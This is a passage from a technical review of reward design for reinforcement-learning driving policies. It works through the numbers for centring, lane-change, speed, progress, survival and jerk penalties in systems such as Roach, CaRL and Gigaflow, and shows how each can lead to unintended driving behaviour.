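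Staying at the centre of the track can slow a car in bends. A racing driver enters a bend on the outside, cuts to the inside and drifts out again, which makes the curve gentler and allows a higher speed. The rally cars of Jaritz and colleagues did not learn this, which the team attributes to the network's lack of anticipation and to the car always trying to stay at the centre of the track. With the offset in the reward, the car hit objects 2.3 times per kilometre instead of 9.2, but its average speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the racing line, since much of the extra speed without the offset may have come from reckless driving.

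Keeping to the centreline slows a car in bends, and the loss is greater where the car has more room to either side. On a 90° bend with a centreline radius of 20 m, a car that can use 3 m on either side, as on a wide track, can follow an arc with a radius of about 37 m. Cornering speed at a given sideways acceleration rises with the square root of the radius, so the car could go 37% faster. In an ordinary traffic lane with 0.5 m to spare on either side, the radius grows only to about 23 m and the gain is 7%. On public roads, then, the centring penalty rarely reduces speed much in a bend, though it can still make the turn less comfortable. Some Gigaflow drivers take wider turns for comfort when the speed-dependent alignment weight k is low, and drivers with a low comfort weight turn more aggressively to stay in lane and collect the centring reward.

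Heading terms have a similar problem at junctions, where the reference path bends sharply. Knox and colleagues describe a CARLA reward by Toromanoff and colleagues in which the heading penalty reaches its maximum at an error of 10° on a straight road but at 25° in a turn. The offset penalty is the same in both.

### Lane changes

An offset term discourages lane changes even if the reward has no term for them. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide, a lane change takes four seconds, and the simulator measures the offset from the nearer centreline. The offset rises to 1.75 m and falls again, averaging 0.875 m. Under the example reward, the lane change loses about 0.4 in discounted reward compared with normal driving. Staying behind a car travelling at 8 m/s loses 0.02 per step, or up to 2 in total, so changing lanes is worthwhile. With a lane weight of 0.2, the lane change loses about 4, so the car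 stays in its lane. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues observed the same effect in Gigaflow, where drivers with a high centring weight stayed in their lane even though a change would have brought more progress.

Other designers penalise lane changes directly, usually to prevent needless weaving. The penalties vary widely, as in two rewards listed by Knox and colleagues. Huegle and colleagues subtract 0.01 per change, the same as for driving 1% below the desired speed for one two-second step, so the penalty matters mostly when the options are otherwise about equal. Min and colleagues subtract 0.25 per change and add 0.5 for overtaking a vehicle. If a car pulls out, passes one vehicle and returns, the two penalties cancel the bonus, leaving only the reward for the extra speed. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of Gigaflow's reward and makes one change, adding a lane-change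 penalty with a weight of up to 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

Such penalties apply whatever the reason for the lane change. Knox and colleagues object that the penalties discourage moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver, which is often the safest thing to do.

When the car needs to change lanes, a designer can measure its offset from the target lane, so that the offset penalty encourages the lane change instead of discouraging it. Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) did this in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for a car that had to merge into heavy traffic before a dead end 5 to 40 m ahead. They applied the heading penalty only once the car was in the target lane, so that it did not discourage the car from steering towards that lane. Their policy learned to edge into the target lane repeatedly until it found a safe gap.

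*Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses separate terms for the two situations. One rewards closeness to the centreline while the car is not changing lanes. The other rewards sideways movement towards the ideal lane and penalises movement away from it. In both designs, the reward depends on someone or something else having chosen the right lane.

### Passing a parked car

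A parked car blocks part of the lane. To get past, the policy must drive 1.5 m off the centreline for three seconds, or 30 steps, at the target speed of 10 m/s. The road is otherwise clear, and the jerk term stays at its usual 0.005 per step. The policy could instead stop on the centreline behind the parked car and earn 0 on every step from then on.

With the example weight of 0.02, the reward for each step of the pass is 0.1 − 0.02 × 1.5 − 0.005 = 0.065. Raising the weight to 0.2 lowers it to 0.1 − 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.005 = −0.205. At a discount factor of 0.99, 30 steps count as much as 26.0 undiscounted steps, and the return from later steps is multiplied by 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

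| | Weight 0.02 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step while passing | 0.065 | −0.205 |
| Total for the pass (× 26.0) | 1.69 | −5.34 |
| Reward per step of normal driving afterwards | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Value of that driving (÷ 0.01, × 0.74) | 6.66 | 3.33 |
| **Value of passing** | **8.35** | **−2.0** |
| **Value of waiting** | **0** | **0** |

The first policy passes and the second waits for ever. On an empty road, both would drive normally, since steady driving earns a positive reward at either weight. Passing is worth about 9.5 − 57.5w at weight w, so the policy switches from passing to waiting when w exceeds about 0.165.

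At a weight of 0.2, the discount factor and the shape of the penalty can also reverse the result. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999, a long drive after the pass counts for much more, and passing is worth about +38. The exponential penalty levels off, which makes passing worth about +3.1, while the squared penalty makes it worth about −3.1.

The example reward subtracts the offset penalty at every step, so a car that passes a parked car faster loses less. At 20 m/s the pass takes 1.5 seconds and is worth about +1.0, ignoring the jerk of speeding up. Nothing in the example reward penalises driving at twice the target speed, so the policy may learn to speed past parked cars. Multiplying the offset by speed, as Jaritz and colleagues do, removes this incentive because the penalty then depends on the distance driven off-centre.

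A published reward can produce the same standstill. Knox and colleagues describe a reward from Liang and colleagues (2018) that adds the car's speed in km/h and subtracts 100 for overlapping the oncoming lane. If the penalty applies at every step, a car passing an obstacle at 30 km/h on a narrow street receives about −70 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for driving on after three seconds in the oncoming lane is weighted at only 4%, so waiting scores higher than passing.

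Gigaflow's lane terms are small enough to avoid this. Even at the maximum centring weight, driving 1.5 m from the preferred line for three seconds loses about 0.035, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The same manoeuvre in Tartu loses up to 0.12, almost half the reward of 0.25 for a waypoint.

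## Rewards for speed and progress

A reward made only of penalties favours standing still, because a stationary car hits nothing, stays in its lane and never jolts its passengers. *CaRL* gives the example of a reward by Lu and colleagues that penalises only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, standing still would be the best policy under that reward. The model learned to drive only because Lu and colleagues also trained it to imitate human drivers, and because cars replayed from recordings ran into it if it stood still.

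A slow car can likewise get misleadingly high safety scores. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine planners in reconstructed street scenes. AD-MLP, which has no camera input, completed only 13% of its route on average but had the best scores of the nine for avoiding collisions and for time to collision.

### The main forms

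Designers reward speed itself, closeness to a target speed, the share of the route covered in each step, or arrival at waypoints and the goal. They can also subtract a penalty for every time step. The table compares these forms on a road with a 10 m/s speed limit, using time steps of 0.1 s. In the two target-speed rows, the reward is 0.1 at the target speed and falls by 0.01 for each metre per second of difference from it.

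| Form | Waiting at a red light | In a queue at 5 m/s | Clear road at 10 m/s | Speeding at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to speed (0.01 × v) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Fixed target speed of 10 m/s | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Target speed lowered by rules for lights and traffic | 0.1 | up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Route completion, in % of a 1 km route | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Bonus of 5 at a waypoint every 50 m | 0 | 5 every 100 steps | 5 every 50 steps | 5 every 33 steps |
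| Cost per time step | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Rewarding speed, closeness to a fixed target speed, or route completion gives the same reward up to the speed limit and differs only above it. For example, a step at 5 m/s covers 0.05% of a 1 km route, and a car that is 5 m/s below its target speed loses 0.05 of the 0.1 reward available.

At a red light, all three rewards are zero, and waiting also delays any reward beyond the junction. Under the example reward, steady driving has a value of 9. A 30-second wait, or 300 steps, discounts that to 9 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.44, so running the light gains about 8.6. The example reward has no red-light term, so the policy would drive through whenever the junction was clear. A designer who rewards speed or distance needs either a red-light penalty larger than this gain or a rule that ends the episode when the car runs the light.

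Queues cause less trouble, because a car moving with the traffic at 5 m/s collects 0.05 per step whatever its distance from the car ahead. Closing the gap from 10 m to 5 m earns only a one-time reward of 0.5 for the five extra metres of progress.

### Speed as distance

In a step of 0.1 s, a car travelling at v m/s covers 0.1v metres, and the example speed term gives a reward of 0.01v if v is no more than the 10 m/s target. The reward is therefore 0.1 per metre at any speed up to the target. At 10 m/s, the 1 km trip takes 1,000 steps at 0.1 each, for a total of 100. At 5 m/s, it takes 2,000 steps at 0.05 each, which is also 100. The speed term thus rewards distance, and driving faster over a fixed distance doesn't increase the total.

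Discounting usually makes a faster trip worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the speed term is worth 10 at the start of the trip if the car drives at 10 m/s, and 5 if it drives at 5 m/s. *CaRL* acknowledges that its reward doesn't encode any preference for arriving sooner, and relies on a discount factor of 0.99 to provide one.

The drawback is that designers choose the discount factor mainly for reasons other than speed. With a factor of 0.999, the slow trip is worth 68% as much as the fast one, and with 0.9999 it is worth 95% as much. A designer who raises the factor so that the policy looks further ahead also weakens its incentive to drive fast. The incentive is also weaker near the destination. Even with a factor of 0.99, a car that covers the last 100 m at half speed still collects 68% of the value.

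Knox and colleagues compare rewards by their undiscounted returns because they regard discounting as part of the learning method, not the task. With a pure distance reward, an hour-long crawl has the same undiscounted return as a 100-second drive over the same distance. Their approach implies that the reward itself should account for journey time if it matters to the passengers.

A penalty at every time step does this directly. If the designer subtracts 0.02 per step, the fast trip loses 20 and the slow trip loses 40, which reduces the speed term's total of 100 to 80 for the fast trip and 60 for the slow one. A large penalty can make crashing score better than waiting, as with the stopped lorry earlier, but at 0.02 per step a car that waits forever loses only 2 in discounted reward. The example reward already includes a small penalty of this kind, because its offset and jerk terms together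 subtract 0.01 from a typical step. If the car drives equally smoothly and accurately at both speeds, the complete reward therefore totals 90 for the fast trip and 80 for the slow one.

A tight time limit also favours the faster car. If the episode stops after 60 seconds, a car at 10 m/s has collected 60 from the speed term and a car at 5 m/s only 30. The difference largely disappears if the training code adds the critic's estimate at the cut-off, because that estimate includes the reward the slow car would collect over its remaining distance. Many limits are too loose to have this effect. Lin and colleagues stop their test drives at 50 seconds, but the reference drive takes 20, so a car could average 40% of the reference speed and still arrive.

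The distance is not always fixed. In some training set-ups, including the one Yin and colleagues used for *Pictura*, a car that reaches its goal immediately receives a new one. A faster car then covers more ground in the same time and collects more reward, even without discounting.

### Roach's target speed

Roach is a CARLA policy that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained with PPO to serve as a teacher for camera-based policies. Its reward is the best-known example of a target speed set by rules. At each step of 0.1 s it pays

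1 − |s − s*|/6 − 0.5 × p − h − 0.1 × c

where s is the car's speed and s* the desired speed, both in metres per second. The distance from the centre line of the planned route is p, in metres, and the heading error is h, in radians. The last term applies when the steering command, which runs from −1 to 1, changes by more than 0.01 from one step to the next, in which case c is 1 instead of 0.

The episode ends with a penalty of 1 + s if the car hits something or runs a red light or stop sign. It ends with a penalty of 1 if the car strays more than 3.5 m from the route's centre line or stays below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds.

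On a clear road, the desired speed is 6 m/s, about 22 km/h. As the car approaches an obstacle, the reward code lowers the desired speed in proportion to the remaining distance, down to zero. The code finds obstacles with the hazard detector of CARLA's Autopilot, a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's exact data. The detector treats vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs as hazards.

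A car that drives at 6 m/s on a clear road, 0.2 m from the centre line and pointing along the lane, receives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 per step. It also receives 0.9 when stopped at a red light with the same offset and heading, because the desired speed there is zero. Stopping on a clear road reduces the reward to −0.1. The policy therefore has no reason to run the light, and it gets useful feedback at every step, which Zhang and colleagues say helped training substantially. Ending the episode deters crashes more than the collision penalty does. A collision at 6 m/s is penalised by 7, but with Roach's discount factor of 0.99, the car also loses about 90 in future reward.

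This reward is as high for an approved stop as for driving. Policies have exploited this weakness by waiting at green lights, which a later section covers. The parked car from the previous section would cause a similar problem. The desired speed is zero close behind it, so the ego vehicle receives the full speed reward for waiting. If it pulls out by 1.5 m for three seconds, it loses 0.75 per step, or 19.5 in discounted reward, and then gets no more per step than it did by waiting. The 90-second rule eventually ends the wait, but when the ego vehicle first stops, that end is too far in the future to affect the return.

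Detector errors also cause errors in the reward. Zhang and colleagues report that Roach slows down on motorways for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the detector counted them as obstacles during training. Roach also tends to collide after right turns, since the detector searches a sector of about 40° and misses vehicles and pedestrians to the right. Zhang and colleagues recommend a better detector or a reward calculated from the simulator's data.

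Rules also set the desired position. A route-search algorithm picks the lane and where to change lanes, and the 3.5 m limit forces the policy to follow its choice. If another vehicle occupies the target lane at the chosen place, Roach has to stop and wait, possibly in the middle of a fast road. *CaRL* reports that Roach often failed to stop and collided during the lane change.

They argue that rewards of this kind limit a policy's performance by treating the rules' decisions as optimal. Even so, Roach outperformed the Autopilot, whose detector it had used in training, although those tests left out the leaderboard's staged emergencies. The Autopilot could brake only at full force and sometimes got stuck in dense traffic, whereas Roach could learn when and how hard to brake. Roach's collision penalty also applied to obstacles that the detector had missed. But where the rules set the wrong speed,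 better driving lowers the return. For example, Roach gains nothing by exceeding 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), while traffic on the newer CARLA leaderboard drives at up to 80 km/h.

Think2Drive, a later CARLA policy, combines a rule-based target speed with a reward for distance. Its code is not public, so *CaRL* rebuilt it from the published description. In that version, the target is 80% of the speed limit on a clear road. Behind another vehicle on the route, the target falls from that value at 20.5 m to zero at 8 m, regardless of how fast the vehicle ahead is moving. Where the limit is 30 km/h, the clear-road target is 6.7 m/s, but a car 12 m behind traffic moving at that speed has a target of only 2.1 m/s. At 6.7 m/s, the rule requires a gap of about three seconds, and the policy loses speed reward if it keeps up with denser traffic.

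The distance term, which adds 1 per metre, makes driving worth more than waiting, but it also weakens the incentive to keep to the target speed. For each metre per second above the target, the speed term falls by 0.13. If the code calculates the reward once per action, every 0.1 s, the car covers an extra 0.1 m in that time, which cancels about three-quarters of the penalty.

Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, train one policy to drive on an empty road and another to follow a vehicle, so that clear roads and queues don't share one speed term. The controller applies the lower of the two policies' accelerations. The car-following reward peaks at a gap of 2 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, so a car that stops 2 m behind a stationary vehicle earns the full gap reward. If the leader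 speeds away, the empty-road policy holds the car to its desired speed. The combined controller had no crashes in their tests, which covered only acceleration and braking behind a leader.

### Progress along the route

*CaRL* rewards route completion instead of speed. The reward at each step is the percentage of the route covered in that step, reduced by penalty factors described in a later section. The car can collect at most 100 points, however long it drives, so it can't accumulate unlimited reward by driving in circles or waiting.

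Dividing by the route length also means that a fixed penalty offsets the reward for more metres of driving on a longer route. CaRL subtracts 1 point for a collision and ends the episode. That point equals the reward for 10 m of driving on a 1 km route and 20 m on a 2 km route. This hardly affects CaRL on CARLA, where all its training routes are about 1 km long, but it would matter if the lengths varied widely.

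Waypoint bonuses reward progress with larger, less frequent amounts. In the *Pictura* reward of Yin and colleagues, a car earns 1 for coming within a set distance of a waypoint, between 2 and 12 m depending on the simulated driver. At the final goal, the car must also be travelling below a set speed, so a driver with a low speed threshold has to brake to get the bonus.

Two smaller terms apply between waypoints. A car moving above 2.5 m/s in the direction of its lane receives 0.0025 per second, and any car that is moving or accelerating loses 0.000025 per second. The first term discourages standing still but is the same at 3 m/s as at 13 m/s. The second amounts to only 0.09 over an hour of driving, so it gives the car almost no incentive to hurry. In this reward, too, the main reason to drive faster is to reach the next waypoint sooner.

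Knox and colleagues object to rewarding every metre of progress equally. They compare two taxi services. One always drops its passengers halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50% progress and would average 45 per trip under the example reward, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. They suspect that passengers are generally worst off when left far from both the start and the destination. The harm also depends on the purpose of the trip, since a passenger on the way to a chemist's may need urgent medicine or only want a snack.

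A policy rewarded in proportion to the distance it covers along the route has no incentive to stop halfway on an open road, because driving on earns more. Rewarding partial progress becomes a problem when the second half of the route is harder. Suppose the car can't safely cross a junction at the midpoint. Driving there and stopping earns half the reward, while refusing the trip earns nothing, so the reward favours leaving the passenger stranded at the junction.

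A bonus for arrival separates the two services because only one of them reaches the destination. However, discounting makes such a distant bonus almost worthless at the midpoint. A designer could instead reward later metres more, for example by making the total reward proportional to the square of the share of the route completed. Half the trip would then earn 25% of the full reward, but the first tenth would earn only 1%, which leaves very little reward for an untrained policy that rarely gets further.

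### Driving above the limit

A reward for speed or distance gives extra reward for speeding unless another term prevents it. Capping the example speed term deters speeding only weakly once rewards are discounted. With the cap, the 1 km trip at 20 m/s takes 500 steps and earns 50 instead of 100 before discounting, but the discounted totals are 9.9 and 10.0. The difference is so small that a slight advantage elsewhere, such as getting past a parked car sooner, can make speeding worthwhile.

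Hart and colleagues use a much sharper limit. Their speed term is the car's speed divided by the desired speed, but it drops to zero as soon as the car exceeds the desired speed. They set the desired speed to 15 m/s, so a car at 15.1 m/s earns zero, the same as a parked car. If the car's speed varies evenly around 15 m/s, it loses the reward on half its steps. Holding 14.5 m/s earns 0.97 on every step, so the policy does best to stay slightly below the desired speed.

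*CaRL* multiplies the progress reward by a factor that falls from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Where the limit is 30 km/h, a car at 32 km/h travels 7% farther per step, but the factor is 0.75, so its progress reward is 20% lower than at the limit. Speeding therefore reduces the reward immediately, but the policy can still accelerate briefly to avoid a collision, which would end the episode.

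The *Pictura* reward includes a speeding penalty that the original Gigaflow reward lacks. It applies only when a driver exceeds the limit by more than 2 m/s (about 7 km/h), so all drivers can use that margin to reach their waypoints sooner without being penalized for speeding. Above the margin, the penalty per step ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the simulated driver. For a driver with a penalty of 0.5, two steps of speeding cancel the reward for one waypoint, while a driver with a penalty near zero can speed with almost no penalty.

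### After the route is finished

nuPlan simulations always last 15 seconds, even if the car has already completed its route. When *CaRL*'s developers trained on nuPlan with route completion alone, a car that had finished could earn nothing more and had little reason to avoid a crash. They found that the policies drove aggressively to make progress quickly and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions.

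They solved this with a *survival bonus*, a constant reward for every step until the simulation stops or an infraction ends it:

new reward = (1 − b) × old reward + b × 100/N

Here N is the number of steps, 150, and b is the share of the total reward assigned to survival, 0.6. Each step the car survives earns 0.4 points, or 60 over the full 15 seconds, and completing the route earns the other 40. A car that completes the route in ten seconds can still earn another 20 points by not crashing in the remaining five.

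The survival bonus can also change which driving style scores higher when neither car finishes its route. Suppose a hasty car covers 90% of its route in ten seconds and then crashes, while a careful one covers 80% in the full 15 seconds. Ignoring discounting and all other penalties, the old reward gives the hasty car 89 points (90 minus a collision penalty of 1) and the careful car 80. With the survival bonus, the hasty car gets 35.6 + 40 = 75.6 and the careful car gets 32 + 60 = 92.

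A parked car also collects the 60 points for survival, so this bonus makes progress a smaller part of the total. The bonus works on nuPlan partly because the simulation has a fixed length, so a car can't earn more by taking longer. On CARLA, where reaching the end of the route also ends the episode, the same bonus would reward the car for arriving later.

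## Penalties for harsh acceleration, jerk and steering

A reward for speed or distance is highest for a car that reaches its target speed as quickly as the simulator allows and brakes as late as possible. Designers add penalties for acceleration, jerk or steering to make the ride tolerable. These penalties usually have small weights, but they can make the car less safe by discouraging hard braking, since a car often brakes hardest when it is avoiding a crash.

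### Measuring harshness

A simulator provides the car's speed and steering angle at every step. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) derive the other quantities from these two with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel and ignores tyre slip. In the table, v is the speed, δ the front-wheel angle, L the distance between the axles and Δt the duration of each step.

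| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | Speeding up or braking | (new v − old v) / Δt |
| Steering rate | How fast the front wheel turns | (new δ − old δ) / Δt |
| Yaw rate | How fast the car itself turns | v × tan δ / L |
| Lateral acceleration | The sideways push in a bend | v × yaw rate |
| Jerk, in either direction | How suddenly the push changes | (new acceleration − old acceleration) / Δt |

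Steering angle alone is a poor measure of comfort because lateral acceleration also depends on speed. For a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase, a wheel angle of 5° produces a lateral acceleration of 0.8 m/s² at 5 m/s and 7 m/s² at 15 m/s. Yet Abouelazm and colleagues found that driving rewards usually measure steering smoothness by penalising either large angles or counter-steering. A penalty on large angles also applies to every slow, gentle turn at a junction.

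A jerk penalty alone also misses hard steady cornering, because once a car has settled into a bend, its lateral acceleration is constant and its jerk is zero. On a bend with a 20 m radius, a car at the example reward's target speed of 10 m/s has a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², but the jerk term subtracts nothing. Limiting lateral acceleration to 3 m/s² would bring the speed down to 7.7 m/s.

Shorter time steps amplify speed errors when jerk is calculated from speed, because the calculation divides by Δt twice. If one recorded speed is 0.01 m/s too high, the calculated jerk is wrong by 1, −2 and 1 m/s³ over three steps of 0.1 s. With steps of 0.05 s, the errors are 4, −8 and 4 m/s³.

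A simulator without measurement noise has a similar problem if the policy chooses accelerations directly. Changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² between two steps of 0.1 s gives a jerk of 10 m/s³. The example reward subtracts 0.25 for this, nearly as much as it gives for three steps of normal driving. PPO picks its actions partly at random during training, so an untrained policy makes such jumps very often.

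Long time steps average out jolts shorter than the step. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) uses one-second steps. In its comfort mode, the reward subtracts the square of the jerk without scaling it. A car that goes from steady driving to braking at 3 m/s² receives a penalty of 9 in that step, six times the largest speed reward available.

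### Where the limits come from

The example reward divides jerk by 2 m/s³, as does the reward of Hart and colleagues. They consider 2 m/s² a comfortable acceleration and reason that reaching it from zero in one second involves about as much jerk as a passenger will accept. Their car-following reward also penalises any situation that would require braking harder than 2 m/s², which encourages the policy to slow down early.

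Research on passengers supports limiting both acceleration and jerk but does not establish a single limit. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by de Winkel and colleagues that links discomfort to acceleration, jerk and the direction of motion. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take their limits from Bae and colleagues, who defined three levels. The strictest is based on data about standing passengers losing their balance on public transport, the middle one on thresholds for seated passengers, and the loosest on the extremes of observed human driving. The two levels meant for cars allow harder braking than acceleration.

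nuPlan's comfort limits come from recorded human driving, so they describe what drivers did and only indirectly what passengers liked. *SimLingo* (2025) lists the values as another benchmark, Bench2Drive, adopted them. The table sets them beside the limits in two rewards, one of them from Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, and the thresholds that Rahmani and colleagues give as typical for reporting results.

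| Limits | Longitudinal acceleration (m/s²) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and colleagues | 2 when braking | – | 2 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | – | 3 | 4 |
| nuPlan | −4.05 to 2.40 | 4.89 | 4.13 longitudinal, 8.37 in total |

nuPlan also limits the yaw rate to 0.95 radians per second, at which a 90° turn takes about 1.7 seconds, and the rate of change of the yaw rate to 1.93 radians per second squared. Its longitudinal jerk limit is twice the "comfortable" 2 m/s³. Limits from one simulator do not necessarily suit another. The developers of *CaRL* had no human reference values for CARLA's vehicle physics, so they set wide bounds and accept that the result might be uncomfortable in a real car.

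In nuPlan, a drive that breaks any comfort limit scores zero for comfort (Karnchanachari et al.). This lowers the overall score by only 12.5 points out of 100 at most, because comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16.

Bench2Drive consists of 220 short CARLA routes, each built around one difficult situation, and its comfort score, which uses the nuPlan limits, had several faults. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report that confusion between 10 and 20 steps per second doubled the calculated jerk, and that too short a smoothing window let noise through. The code also scored each second separately, and any second spent stationary passed every test. Across eight driving models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. Scoring comfort per metre driven reduced this correlation to 0.06. With the corrected measure, they no longer found a trade-off between comfort and driving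 score among models at similar speeds, which suggests that comfort conflicts mainly with speed.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also criticizes this metric. The limits describe ordinary driving, but Bench2Drive's situations often require a hard brake or a sharp swerve, so a car can lose comfort points for reacting correctly. A per-step comfort penalty in a reward has the same problem, because it is largest when the car is avoiding a crash.

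### The shape of the penalty

Suppose a car travelling at constant speed has to brake at 4 m/s². The policy can reach that deceleration in a single 0.1 s step, with a jerk of 40 m/s³, or over half a second (8 m/s³) or two seconds (2 m/s³). The table shows the total undiscounted jerk penalty for each choice.

| Penalty per step | Over 0.1 s | Over 0.5 s | Over 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared: 0.01 × (j/2)² | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
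| Absolute: 0.01 × j/2, ignoring the sign | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Threshold: 0.01 if j is above 5 m/s³ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Squared, with (j/2)² capped at 4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the squared jerk penalty consistently favours gentler braking. The absolute penalty adds up to the same total however quickly the policy applies the brakes, because jerk multiplied by time equals the change in acceleration. It discourages alternating between throttle and brake, but doesn't encourage the policy to apply the brakes gradually.

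Saxena and colleagues use linear penalties of this kind for jerk and steering rate. Their printed formula lacks the absolute-value signs, so taken literally it would reward a car for braking harder and harder. This is probably a typo, since the other terms have the signs.

Distelzweig and colleagues and Rowe and colleagues both follow Gigaflow in using threshold penalties. At each step, the reward code counts how many of three limits the car is breaking (3 m/s² of longitudinal acceleration, 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ of jerk) and multiplies the count by a weight, which is at most 0.05 in Rowe and colleagues' version. Because the penalty ignores how far the car exceeds each limit, the car loses less reward for one violent step than for five moderately harsh ones.

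At that weight and with 0.1 s steps, a car that stops from 10 m/s at 8 m/s² exceeds the longitudinal limit for about 13 steps and incurs a penalty of 0.65. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes twice as long and incurs a penalty of 1.25, while stopping at just under 3 m/s² incurs none. The penalty therefore encourages gentle braking when there is room. Once the car must exceed the limit, however, braking as hard as possible minimizes the penalty, which suits an emergency but not an ordinary stop begun slightly too late.

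Threshold penalties on steering behave in the same way. Under Roach's fixed steering penalty, a wild swerve loses no more than a small correction.

### The emergency stop

Abouelazm and colleagues warn that penalising hard braking can conflict with safety. The example reward heavily penalises even emergency braking. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car has to brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit of grip on a dry road. Reaching that deceleration in 0.2 s means a jerk of 40 m/s³ for two steps. The jerk term subtracts 0.01 × (40/2)² = 4 at each step, or 8 in total.

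As calculated earlier, a crash lowers the return by 29. If the chance of a crash without braking is p, braking avoids an expected loss of 29p but lowers the return by 8. It therefore raises the expected return only when p is greater than 8/29, or about 28%. If the chance of hitting the child were one in four, a policy that maximises this reward would not brake, because the penalty for passenger discomfort would exceed the expected loss from a crash.

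Capping the squared ratio at 4 reduces the penalty to 0.04 for each of the two steps, or 0.08 in total. Braking then has the higher expected return at any crash risk above about 0.3%.

The calculation behind both thresholds assumes that braking always prevents the crash and that the crash would otherwise happen at once. If the crash were a second away, discounting would reduce its penalty to about 26 and raise the first threshold to about 30%. The calculation also leaves out everything after the first 0.2 s. Releasing the brakes over two steps at the end of the stop subtracts about 7 more under the squared penalty, and stopping completely and then accelerating back to 10 m/s at 2 m/s² loses about 2.5 in speed reward.

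Including these raises the thresholds to about 60% for the squared penalty and 9% for the capped one. With the capped penalty, nearly all of the loss comes from lost speed. A policy can do better by releasing the brakes as soon as the danger has passed.

The policy could also brake more gradually. Taking a second to reach 8 m/s² reduces the first penalty from 8 to 1.6, but the car needs nearly 4 m more to stop.

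With the cap, slamming on the brakes in one step loses 0.04, while applying them comfortably over two seconds loses 0.20, as the table above shows, so the policy learns to jolt its passengers at every firm stop. One remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of jerk up to 2 m/s³ and linearly from there. The three ways of braking in the table would then lose 0.39, 0.35 and 0.20, so harsher braking would again lose more. The emergency stop would lose 0.78 on the first two steps, and braking would give a higher expected reward than not braking when the crash risk is above about 2.7%, again counting only the jerk of applying the brakes.

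A smaller jerk weight also helps. Hart and colleagues use the plain squared penalty and let their policy brake at up to 9 m/s², but their jerk weight is 0.004 against a speed reward of up to 1. Relative to the speed reward, that is 25 times smaller than in the example reward. With the same ratio, the example's emergency stop would lose 0.32 and would be worthwhile above a crash risk of about 1%. The drawback is that a smaller weight encourages smooth driving less at all other times.

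### Training without a comfort term

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, a set of tests for driving policies trained in PufferDrive. One of their policies learned through self-play from a reward that covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They ran this policy on nuPlan's Val14 test set and compared it with PDM, a rule-based planner that generates 15 ways of following the lane and picks the best by a score that includes comfort.

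| | Simple-reward policy | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| Val14: comfort | 39.2 | 94.7 |
| Val14: overall score | 67.2 | 92.1 |
| interPlan: comfort | 11.3 | 93.8 |
| interPlan: overall score | 42.1 | 41.7 |

interPlan is a set of 80 harder scenarios built on nuPlan. The simple-reward policy slightly outscored PDM there while driving far more roughly, which a benchmark that gives comfort so little weight allows. On Val14, comfort explains only about 7 of the 25 points between the two planners. Much of the rest comes from time to collision, on which the learned policy also did poorly.

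BehaviorBench's own comfort score is finer-grained because it counts how many of the three limits in the reward above a car breaks at each step. The policy scored 28 out of 100 on 1,000 difficult scenes with rule-based traffic, which means it broke more than two of the three limits per step on average.

Another possible cause, besides the missing comfort term, is that the policy chose accelerations and steering angles directly, and nothing prevented it from jumping between extremes from one step to the next. A second experiment isolates the effect of the comfort weight better. Distelzweig and colleagues trained another policy that receives its reward weights as an input, a method covered in a later section, and chooses jerk instead of acceleration. When they changed only its comfort weight, from 0.015 to zero, comfort violations rose from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive.

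Removing the comfort term also raised the average speed from 8.95 to 9.79 m/s, while the at-fault collision rate rose only from 3.7% to 3.9%. At this weight, the comfort term made the car slower and smoother without making it noticeably more likely to crash. Halving the speed limit given to the policy, from 20 to 10 m/s, produced almost as many extra violations as removing the comfort term. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that this was because the car had to brake more often to stay below the limit.

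### Smoothness through the action space

Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that a penalty can make harsh driving rarer but cannot rule it out, because the policy can always trade comfort for progress. They examined PufferDrive's standard controls, in which the policy picks one of seven accelerations and one of 13 steering commands. It can switch from full braking to full throttle within one 0.1 s step. Policies trained this way avoid collisions through last-second manoeuvres that no passenger would accept, and they score well on safety partly because the simulator permits such manoeuvres.

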